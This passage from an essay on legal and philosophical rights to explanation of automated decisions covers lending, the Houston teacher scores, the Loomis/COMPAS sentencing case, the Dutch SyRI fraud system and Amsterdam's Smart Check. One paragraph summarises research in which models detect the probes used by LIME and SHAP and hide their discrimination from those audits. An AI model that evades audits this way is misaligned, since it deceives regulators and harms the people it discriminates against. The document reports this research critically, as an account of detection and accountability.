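The formula in the example uses years in the current job but not the applicant's sex. Women may have fewer years in their current job if they more often leave work to look after children. The lender refuses the woman but approves a man who also earns $30,000 and has also missed two payments, because he has been in his job for nine years. Her letter correctly gives length of employment as a reason, but she can't tell from it how many other women the same rule excludes.

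To find that out, someone has to compare approval rates. If 200 women and 200 men apply, and the lender approves 80 of the women and 120 of the men, the rates are 40% and 60%. This gap doesn't by itself prove that the lender has done anything wrong. It also matters whether years in a job predict repayment well enough to justify the gap, and whether another factor would predict it as well with a smaller gap. American lawyers call such an effect disparate impact, as opposed to disparate treatment, in which a lender treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve raised a similar concern about real lending data, warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending.

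Comparisons between individuals can also suggest discrimination when group figures do not. In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, had given him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The bank could identify the factors behind the decisions people had complained about, such as credit scores and existing debts. Those explanations might have kept some customers from suspecting discrimination, but the department needed data on other applicants to determine whether it had occurred.

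Such data can be hard to get. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex, so investigators often have to estimate these from names and addresses. An individual applicant can't make these estimates because she doesn't have other people's applications.

A system-level explanation could show that a model relies heavily on a suspicious factor, but Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) how a lender could defeat this check. LIME and SHAP are two popular attribution methods that test a model on artificial variations of real cases. The researchers built models that detected the artificial cases and discriminated only in the real ones. One of these models sorted loan applicants by sex, yet the methods often ranked a harmless factor as the most important. An investigator who compared the model's decisions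 on real men and women would still have found the discrimination. The philosopher Maya Krishnan similarly argues that people can often look for bias without understanding how a model works inside.

Group figures are therefore better than refusal letters for detecting discrimination. The committee's hope of deterring discrimination was more reasonable in 1976, when a prejudiced loan officer might have struggled to invent a respectable reason, than it is now that a formula produces one automatically. Letters are still useful as evidence, for example if a lawyer collects many and finds that the lender gave different reasons to applicants with similar records.

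The legal force of group figures is now in doubt, however. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed to stop recognising disparate-impact claims under the ECOA. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the bureau on 29 October 2026 for eliminating or narrowing three protections in Regulation B. If disparate-impact claims are among the three, as the proposal suggests, an applicant who obtained the approval rates might no longer be able to rely on them under the ECOA.

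### What California and Colorado will require

California and Colorado will add their own duties to explain automated decisions from 1 January 2027. California's apply to significant decisions that a business makes without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must understand the system's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Colorado's law is broader. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the system only has to be more than a trivial factor in the decision and affect its outcome.

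In California, a business must tell people in advance that it uses such a system and how the system works. Afterwards, people can ask what happened in their own case. According to the National Law Review, the business must then state its specific purpose in plain language, without generic terms. It must also explain the system's logic, meaning how it processed the person's information to produce its output, and how the business used that output. This is close to what the CJEU required for CK. The business generally must also let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn it.

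Loan applicants may gain less from California's rules than they expect. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* lists decisions to grant or deny lending services among those the rules cover. But the underlying privacy law exempts much of the personal information that banks handle under federal financial privacy law. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that Colorado's act applies to various kinds of data that California's rules exempt.

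Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before it took effect, the Colorado General Assembly replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which relies mainly on notices, correction of data and human review. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the company must describe in plain language the decision and the system's role in it. The person can then ask for the name of the system and its developer, and for the types and sources of the personal data it used. She can correct false data, though not a score or a prediction, and have a human reconsider the decision if this is "commercially reasonable". The company may withhold trade secrets but must tell her that it has done so.

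The bill itself doesn't mention reasons for the decision. The state's attorney general had to write rules to fill in the details. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), added a duty to state the principal reasons specifically and gave "credit score and length of employment" as an example of a sufficient answer. Under the draft, a company that couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons would break the law, which is much the same position as in the CFPB's withdrawn circular of 2022. The draft also required companies to disclose any inferences behind a decision and the data that led to them. For example, an employer that had guessed an applicant's socioeconomic status from her work history and location would have to tell her so. Such a disclosure might let one person recognise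 a proxy that an ordinary refusal letter wouldn't reveal.

The department has since revised and adopted the rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company can decline human review of a decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that businesses could not base plans on the department's assurance that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

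In Colorado, a lender that sends the federal refusal letter does not have to send a second one if it adds the information the state requires. The applicant in the example would learn where the lender got her payment record, and could have a wrongly recorded missed payment removed. Neither state's law requires the lender to tell her that an income of $40,000 would have been enough.

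## Dismissed teachers and a sentenced defendant: being able to contest a score

To contest a decision, a person has to find a mistake in it and show it to someone who can change the result. European law links explanation to this ability, as CK's case showed. A one-line reason may be enough for a loan applicant to contest a refusal if the reason is false, for example if it cites missed payments and she never missed one. But if the mistake is in a calculation that only a software company has seen, a list of reasons won't help her find it.

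The teachers in Washington, D.C. who lost their jobs because of IMPACT were in this position. *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) reports that the city dismissed roughly the lowest-scoring 2% of teachers in 2010 and 5% in 2011. Much of each score came from a value-added model, which uses students' annual test results to estimate how much their teacher contributed. Poverty also affects test results, and 88% of students in the city's poorest ward came from low-income families, compared with nearly a quarter in the richest. The American Statistical Association has warned that teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores and that rankings based on such models are unstable.

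Rubel and colleagues argue that dismissing a teacher wrongs her if the dismissal relies on a system she could not reasonably endorse. If they are right, even a clear explanation of an unreliable score would not have made the dismissals acceptable. But a teacher still had to know how the model had produced her score to show that it was wrong.

### Houston's teacher scores

Houston's school district introduced value-added scores for teachers in the 2011–12 school year, using EVAAS, a program it licensed from the software company SAS. Roughly, the program compared the progress of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate was, to get an index. If a teacher's students improved by 3 points less than average and the standard error was 1.4 points, her index would be about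 −2.1, and she would receive the lowest of five ratings. With a standard error of 3 points, her index would be −1, which the district treated as no detectable difference from the average.

From 2012 to 2014, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district also made low scores a reason for not renewing a contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union named twelve members who had lost their contracts over low scores. None had gone through formal termination proceedings, because they had resigned, retired or moved to other posts.

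The union and nine teachers sued the district in 2014. They relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. A teacher's contract can give her a property interest in her job. The district asked for judgment without a trial. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused it for one of the teachers' claims.

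Under earlier rulings, a school district must tell a teacher why it wants to dismiss her in enough detail for her to show any error. The court found ample evidence that Houston's teachers could not show errors in their scores. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to check them. The district conceded that teachers could not recalculate their scores themselves. The teachers' expert had tried and failed, despite having much more access to the code than a teacher would get.

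Even a proven mistake would have been hard to correct. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate one score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, and that the new analysis might change everyone else's scores. The court concluded that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind all the others.

The court in the Houston teachers' case relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs because of drug tests. The urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They had learned how the laboratory worked and had cross-examined its director, but the appeals court held that they needed a chance to test the samples themselves. Houston's teachers had similarly received a general description of EVAAS and a list of their own students.

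The court wrote that if a public agency makes such serious decisions using secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy". The court did not want to force SAS to reveal its trade secrets.

The teachers lost their other claims. They had argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational measure of teaching, but the court held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". They had also complained that the system did not show them how to earn a better rating. The court thought it was enough that the teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score and had general information about how the system worked.

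The two sides settled the surviving claim before trial. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement by the national teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. The agreement did not require anyone to explain the old scores. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

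A year before the Houston ruling, another court had accepted a secret score in a case where a man's freedom was at stake. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any involvement but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe to estimate the risk that offenders will commit further crimes. Loomis scored as high risk on all three scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge nevertheless mentioned them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation. The judge then sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement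 and five of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and his case reached the state's highest court as *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). He argued that due process entitled him to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check the scores because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. He also objected that COMPAS relied on data about groups and took gender into account. Loomis believed that the program counted gender as a risk factor, whereas the state believed that it only compared men with other men.

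The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected these arguments. Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record. If he had been arrested fewer than the twelve times listed there, he could have said so. He could also have argued that other information showed the scores were wrong.

The court gave great weight to how little the scores had affected the sentence. The sentencing judge had said afterwards that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without them. Loomis's lawyer acknowledged that he would not have challenged the sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS.

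However, the court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be decisive when they consider whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. A judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that include the scores must warn the judge that:

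- Northpointe has kept its method secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population
- its makers did not design it for sentencing.

Two justices wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider the scores but not rely on them. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that lawyers on both sides had few answers when the court asked how COMPAS worked. Northpointe had offered to submit a brief, but her colleagues had refused it. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, but it declined in 2017 (Wikipedia, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

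### Why the two courts reached different results

The two scores carried different weight. Houston's lawyers argued that a value-added score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The court replied that, given the district's policies, it "beggars belief" that an officer could freely disregard the score. In Wisconsin, the judge had given other reasons for the sentence, and the Houston court described Loomis's case as involving a "non-determinative factor".

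This distinction depends on the Wisconsin judge's account of his own reasoning. At sentencing, he cited the risk assessment as one reason for calling Loomis "extremely high risk". He may have sincerely believed later that it made no difference, but people don't always know what influenced them, and there was no independent way to check in this case.

The courts also differed on what it takes to check a score. In Wisconsin, it was enough that Loomis could correct the facts that went into the calculation and dispute the result, but in Houston, the teachers needed to be able to test the calculation itself. Loomis could not have run such a test. He knew that COMPAS had counted twelve arrests, but not how much they had raised his scores or exactly whom the program had compared him with.

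Yet Loomis might have lost in Houston too. The Houston court considered whether teachers could verify that their scores were accurate, meaning only that SAS had applied its own formula correctly to the right data. It treated separately whether the formula measured good teaching, and the teachers lost on that question. Loomis mainly doubted that COMPAS was scientifically valid, which is closer to the claim the teachers lost.

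*Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the Wisconsin court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. This criticism seems stronger against the court's view that he had an adequate chance to challenge the scores than against the outcome. If the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, a better chance to challenge them would not have shortened it.

### Vredenburgh's argument for a moral right

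The constitutional guarantee in these cases applies to public authorities, but Vredenburgh defends a moral right to explanation that would also bind private companies, including employers and lenders. She borrows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that rights limit other people's discretion. Such a limit is justified if it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes a burden that nobody could reasonably reject.

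The interest Vredenburgh has in mind is "informed self-advocacy". For this, people need to be able to represent their interests and values to those who make the rules. They also need to know the rules well enough to plan ahead, for instance by gaining the qualifications for a job. She calls this agency. Finally, they need to be able to have mistakes or unfairness in a past decision corrected. She calls this accountability, and it includes what other writers call contestability. Planning depends on accountability, because a teacher has less reason to spend years on a qualification if a miscalculated score could end her career and she couldn't get it corrected.

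The Houston teachers' demands fit this account quite well. The court allowed their complaint that they could not detect mistakes, but rejected their complaint that they did not know how to earn a better rating. The settlement also gave teachers some representation, because the district agreed to set up a panel of teachers and district representatives to recommend changes to the appraisal process.

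Informed self-advocacy matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid. Those at the top can impose obligations and penalties on others but don't fully know how their rules affect people, and those below may not know the rules at all. Vredenburgh accepts that hierarchies can be useful, and limits the duty to explain to institutions that coerce people or distribute goods that they can't easily do without. Punishment is the clearest example, since many people believe that a state may punish someone only if they had a chance to obey its rules.

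To plan, people need a causal explanation that sets out the rules and what generally helps people satisfy them. To influence a rule or contest how it is applied, they need a normative explanation. *The Right to Explanation* calls both "rule-based" because they refer to the institution's rules. Neither has to reconstruct everything that happened inside a model when it assessed one person.

Vredenburgh uses the story of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that people only need evidence that something has gone wrong. Behm applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and took a personality test for each. Every employer rejected him. He had bipolar disorder, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal agency responsible. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family.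 An applicant who learns that she was rejected because of her credit score may not realise that the employer used it to judge whether she was trustworthy, or that it is a doubtful measure of that. If the employer gave its reasons, she could dispute them.

A detailed, easily understood explanation for each person might cost too much, but a cheap, general one might be useless. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and that people get free help from experts in using those descriptions. Welfare caseworkers already do something similar. After Indiana automated its welfare decisions, people it refused for "failure to cooperate" no longer had a caseworker to call who could tell them which document or signature was missing. Experts who see many cases can also spot patterns that no single applicant could.

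An organisation could make decisions with a complex model and explain them with a simpler one. But if the stakes are high and the decision harms people or concerns something they are entitled to, Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures that give them no chance to understand how to comply with the rules. She allows more abstract explanations when an institution distributes benefits, such as jobs, as long as competitors are equally well placed to understand the criteria.

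She may expect too much from general descriptions. One could help the Australian benefit claimants because the rule itself was faulty. Houston's teachers already had one, but it could not reveal a data-entry mistake in one teacher's score. A normative explanation would have helped them argue against the policy, but to find a data-entry mistake, their free experts would also have needed access to the data and the code.

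Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, makes a related argument from personal autonomy. When opaque algorithms help make life-changing decisions, people may be unable to shape their lives effectively according to their own goals and preferences. The argument draws on the value of causal explanation. A teacher who knows what affects her score can change how she teaches or look for a job in another district, even if she has no say in the policy. The argument seems to help Loomis less, because his scores depended largely on a criminal history he could not change.

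### Whether explanations make decisions less accurate

In 2026, Cordasco and Véliz argued in the *Journal of Business Ethics* that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to explanation. An explanation serves this interest only if it gives the actual basis for the decision and someone independent can check it. They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria and cannot set them in advance.

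A driver can check a parking fine by comparing the time on her ticket with the rules on the sign, but the choice of a head teacher may be harder to justify to an outsider. The interviewers may only realise during the interviews what their school needs, and an experienced interviewer may recognise a good candidate before being able to say why. If they had to give every rejected candidate reasons that an outsider could verify, they might rely on years of experience and formal qualifications, and choose a worse head teacher.

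Cordasco and Véliz see a similar trade-off in AI systems. They conclude that a general duty to give such full, or "thick", explanations would systematically make decisions worse. Where organisations owe people these explanations, the duty rests on legality, fairness or trust. Karlan and Kugelberg go further in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that in most cases people have no such right.

Vredenburgh's defenders can reply that many checks do not interfere with the search for good criteria. Once SAS had settled on a formula, checking that it had used the right test results could only have made the scores more accurate. People who contest decisions find errors the decision-maker missed, and the Houston court described accuracy as one of the purposes of due process.

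A complex model may also be no more accurate than one that people can understand. Abrahamson cited research by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which a model with only four variables (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. Courts could apparently have used a tool that was much easier to understand without losing accuracy, although this doesn't show that the same is true in hiring or medicine.

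Another possible reply is that Vredenburgh does not ask for thick explanations. If an organisation keeps its complex model and explains it with a simpler one, its decisions are as accurate as before. But the explanation may then fail the requirement to be true to what decided the case. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, note that critics regard such approximations as after-the-fact rationalisations. Vredenburgh can avoid this problem by calling for a ban on the complex model when the stakes are high, but she then has to accept any loss of accuracy as tolerable. Whether the loss is tolerable depends on its size and on who suffers from the additional errors.

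A different solution is to change the role of the AI system. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that people who use an opaque system can still explain their decisions, as long as the system does not largely replace their own decision-making and leave them only to check its outputs. The Wisconsin court's demand for independent reasons reflects a similar idea. However, a judge can give good independent reasons and still have been swayed by the score.

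Cordasco and Véliz's objection therefore counts more against a general right to explanation than against the demands in these two cases. The teachers and Loomis appealed to the law and fair procedure, which Cordasco and Véliz accept as possible grounds for an explanation.

### Whether an audit, the data or a new hearing would have been enough

An independent audit could have helped Houston's teachers in ways that individual explanations could not. An auditor could have examined the code and data without making SAS's secrets public, and looked for errors across the whole district. The auditor could also have tested whether the method was biased against certain groups, such as teachers of English learners and of high-achieving students, whom Education Week (2017) mentions in its report on the case.

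But an audit the district commissioned might not have satisfied the court, which held that teachers must be able to test the scores on their own behalf. The teachers would at least have needed to choose their own expert. An audit that found no calculation errors also would not have shown whether the scores measured good teaching.

To check her score, a teacher would have needed other students' results as well as her own students', together with SAS's equations, code and assumptions. Even with all of these, few teachers could have repeated the analysis, but one expert working for the union could have done it for all of them, much as Vredenburgh proposes. Access to other students' results would presumably also have required privacy safeguards.

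Texas law already entitled teachers to a hearing, where they could bring a representative, present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, but this was of limited use against a score that nobody at the hearing could check. A hearing that ignored the score and considered evidence from the classroom would have been a real alternative. However, the teachers alleged that the district made supervisors align their ratings of classroom teaching with the value-added scores. The district denied this. If it was true, the classroom evidence was not independent of the score.

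In Loomis's case, an audit would have examined whether the scores were accurate enough to use. The studies available to the court had reached different conclusions. New York had found the scale for reoffending satisfactory. A 2007 study for California's prison department could not recommend COMPAS for individuals, but a later one found it reliable except for the violence scale, which fell short of the usual standard. The news organisation ProPublica analysed data from Broward County, Florida, and found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants, a finding that Northpointe disputed. An explanation of Loomis's own scores could not have settled any of this. Judges would have learned more about how much weight the scores deserved from a study of offenders in Wisconsin.

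With the formula, Loomis could have checked the calculation and shown which parts of his record had raised his scores. He might then have argued, for example, that the formula counted old arrests too heavily. But he would still have needed data on other offenders to show that the weights were wrong.

The new sentencing hearing that Loomis asked for would have addressed his complaint better, provided that it was held before a different judge who had not seen the scores. That judge could have sentenced him without being influenced by the scores and without anyone having to explain COMPAS. The sentence might not have been any shorter, since the seriousness of the crime and his criminal history would still have counted against him.

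## Welfare fraud detection: justifying public power to citizens

From January 2014, a Dutch law allowed the government to use a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") to search the combined records of a whole neighbourhood for signs of fraud without telling the people it flagged. The Houston teachers and Eric Loomis at least knew that a program had scored them. In March 2018, several civil society organisations and two writers sued the state to stop SyRI, and a trade union confederation later joined them.

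### What SyRI linked and flagged

According to the Hague District Court (2020), a project began when two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to link their records. The law listed 17 categories of data they could contribute, including data on people's work, taxes, fines, housing, debts, pensions and benefits. The court found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that the list left out.

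A foundation that processes data for municipalities replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, then compared the records with a risk model. According to the state, the model gave points for each indicator of possible fraud, more for rarer ones, and produced a potential hit if the total reached a cut-off. The foundation decoded the potential hits, and government analysts decided which ones warranted a risk report.

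A risk report marked a person or company as worth investigating. It did not by itself reduce anyone's benefits, but the authorities could keep it for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it. The government had to announce each project in its official gazette, but it did not have to tell residents that it had processed their data or that they were the subject of a risk report. Residents could ask whether they were in the register, but they would have needed some reason to think of asking.

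The government launched five projects under the law, and by its own account it used SyRI only in "problem districts".

### Why the court struck down the law

The state refused to reveal the indicators and the risk model, even to the court, because people could then adjust their behaviour. It gave a few examples of suspicious patterns, such as benefit claimants who register at different addresses but live together. It also said that SyRI only compared existing facts using a "simple decision tree". The court could not check this, but if it was true, SyRI was opaque mainly because the state kept it secret.

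On 5 February 2020, the court held that the provisions authorising SyRI had no binding effect because they violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court did not object to using new technology against fraud and agreed that there was a pressing need to act. But an intrusion into private life must also be proportionate, and the court found the law too opaque for anyone to verify that SyRI's intrusion was.

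People named in a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it. The system might also have made biased connections, for example based on low income or an immigrant background, and nobody outside the government could assess whether officials had prevented this. No independent body checked before a project began whether it needed all the data.

The court was also concerned about people whose data SyRI had processed but whom it had not flagged. They had no decision to contest and no reason to seek a better result next time, but they still had grounds for complaint because they could not find out whether the government had good reason to search their records.

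The successful claimants were organisations acting on behalf of the wider public, not people who could show that SyRI had flagged them. One of the organisations, Privacy First, represents all citizens of the Netherlands. The court dismissed the two writers' claims because they had not shown that the system had processed their data, which is hard to show if the government doesn't tell people. Philip Alston, the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, had warned the court about the threat to the poorest in particular, and called the judgment a "clear victory", according to the American Society of International Law.

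The claimants did not get an explanation, however. They had asked for the risk models from two projects, but the court said they could pursue this in the administrative courts and that its ruling did not oblige the state to hand the models over. It also indicated that other legal safeguards might have compensated for the secrecy. Review by an independent inspector with full access to the model might have been one such safeguard.

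### Lazar's argument from legitimacy and authority

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, offers a theory that accounts for the complaint of people whom a system never flagged. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same to you. His argument has four steps:

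1. Good aims are not normally enough to justify power. Those who hold it must also use it in the right way (procedural legitimacy) and have the right to use it (proper authority).
2. Procedural legitimacy requires them to stay within set limits, follow publicly known rules, treat like cases alike, hear objections and answer for what they do. Proper authority requires the community to have authorised them.
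3. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether both conditions hold. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement.
4. People can only tell this if those in power can explain their decisions, including the part that software plays in them.

The third step is the most controversial, because a government could seemingly meet the first two conditions in secret. Lazar replies that authorisation resembles consent, which counts for little if people don't know what they are consenting to. He imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 1,000 litter constables at random, tells only the constables, and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. The town did choose her, but she can't prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority over you.

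SyRI had a similar weakness. The government had formal authority because parliament had passed the law. But the court found only a few examples of indicators in the legislative history, so it is doubtful that members of parliament knew what they were authorising.

Lazar also argues that limits on power help make citizens the equals of those who govern them, and that people who can't tell whether they are being treated as equals are not being treated as equals. The second claim seems too strong, because if a tax inspector secretly follows fair rules, a taxpayer arguably receives equal treatment but has no assurance of it. Still, people have good reason to demand that assurance before they let a government combine 17 kinds of data about them.

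### Which explanations citizens are owed

Under the publicity requirement, officials need to be able to explain:

- which rules the system applies, and whether anyone changed them to suit the software
- which data it uses, and whether those data are appropriate evidence for the decision
- whether the result would change if a person differed only in a morally irrelevant respect, such as race
- whether a trivial change in the data, or an equally accurate model, would have produced a different result
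- which people made the important choices, and who authorised them to do so.

Lazar classifies most of these as normative explanations, but tracing who made which choices requires a causal one. He also wants officials to disclose the value judgements that designers build into a system, so that citizens can object to them.

Officials owe these explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the people a decision affects. This is the main difference from Vredenburgh's argument, which starts from the individual's interest in informed self-advocacy. This difference also makes the officials' duty less demanding in some ways. Officials need not explain every decision if they can do so when asked, and an explanation of the whole system may be enough. They may assume that their audience is reasonably competent and willing to make an effort.

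Where secrecy is necessary, Lazar would let officials explain a system in confidence to the public's representatives. He thinks the military should do this when it uses AI against an adversary. The Dutch government could have addressed its concern that fraudsters would exploit SyRI's indicators by showing them to a parliamentary committee without publishing them.

However, the community may be satisfied with a system that the people subject to it distrust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which people who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI in welfare decisions, even when the researchers rewarded realistic estimates. A parliament made up mostly of people who have never claimed benefits could make the same mistake.

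Lazar extends the argument to some private companies. Governments leave much copyright enforcement to online platforms, which remove too much material because they want to avoid liability. In effect, the platforms rewrite the law without permission. Lazar holds companies that govern on the public's behalf to nearly the same standards as public authorities, but is less demanding when companies merely exercise market power.

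### Whether opacity is itself the problem

The philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that government by algorithm endangers legitimacy. In his view, public decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. As governments rely more on algorithms that people can neither understand nor influence, governments risk losing legitimacy even if their decisions improve.

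One can reply that an opaque system makes officials' rule less legitimate only indirectly, when it leads them to breach other duties, such as giving reasons, treating like cases alike and considering objections.

Suppose a city uses a neural network to forecast how many people will apply for benefits next month and hires staff accordingly. Nobody can explain the forecast, but no applicant seems to have grounds for complaint. If the city uses a similar network to choose whose homes to inspect, officials can't give those people a reason for the visit or show that they would have treated a similar applicant the same way.

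The reply explains why some opaque systems seem harmless, and it fits the SyRI judgment fairly well. The court objected to the secrecy because it left people's private lives without adequate protection. Lazar can also accept the example, because the forecast gives the city little power over anyone. He would disagree only about a powerful system that nobody outside the government could check but that breached no other duty. Such cases are probably rare when the system is complex, because officials who don't understand it can hardly be sure they are fulfilling their other duties.

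### Pamuk's objection: explanations can create dependence

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk examines how different explanations change the balance of power between citizens, officials and experts. She accepts that counterfactual explanations help people get what they want, but argues that they also give the state more power over those people.

Her example is a system that estimates the risk that a child will come to harm at home. If its explanation listed moving house or giving up alcohol as ways for parents to keep their child, they would have little choice but to try. They couldn't question whether the change made sense, or know which other options the system had left out. The explanation, though meant to empower them, would let the state direct how they live.

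Transparency makes most people dependent on experts, because they can't interpret a technical description of a model themselves. Officials often don't understand the systems either, and rely on specialists from private companies, sometimes the companies that built the systems. These specialists can choose what to emphasise, and voters can't remove them.

Pamuk proposes a "system-level justification", in which officials would explain publicly why a system pursues a particular goal, how they trained it to do so, and which groups gain or lose from it. This is a normative explanation of the whole system, including the people who run it. In the Dutch case, the minister might have had to defend searching only poorer districts, and say how many innocent people the government was prepared to investigate for each fraud it found. Citizens would judge the answers by standards they themselves debate,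 and could respond through parliament, public hearings or protests.

Pamuk contrasts this with Lazar's approach, which she thinks relies too much on established procedural standards. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the UK government cancelled school-leaving exams and used an algorithm to predict students' A-level grades from their schools' past results and their rank within the school. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. She argues that the algorithm met Lazar's criteria, since it had proper authorisation, followed rules and did not discriminate by any legally protected characteristic. The government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years, and this explanation showed people whom to blame and for what. After protests, the head of the exams regulator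 and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

The example shows that a government can follow proper procedures and still treat people unfairly. Lazar doesn't deny this, because he treats justifying a decision's content as a separate requirement. He and Pamuk also agree that explanations should usually cover whole systems and reveal the values behind them. Pamuk mainly adds the demand that officials defend those values in public, even if they have broken no rule.

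Pamuk's proposal doesn't remove the need for experts, because someone has to calculate who gains and loses. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials published unusually detailed information about a child welfare tool and commissioned outside evaluations, yet researchers still disagree about whether it is biased. Pamuk objects that the county never publicly defended its goals to the families most affected. Such a defence would not have settled the researchers' dispute, but it would have given those families something they could challenge without understanding the statistics.

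### Amsterdam's explainable model

Amsterdam tried to avoid SyRI's secrecy when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city began designing it in 2019. The city found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications it investigated, and officials hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more errors.

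The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that essentially adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff could see directly what had raised an applicant's score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including a person's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It learned from 3,400 earlier investigations and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. An employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, and another made the final decision on benefits, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Algorithm Register, a government database.

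The city also gave journalists the code and several versions of the model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses how the original version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
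| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, a model generally can't produce equal results for them on all such measures at once. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

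Engineers corrected most of this by changing how much weight the model gave to different people's past cases during training. In 2023, the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

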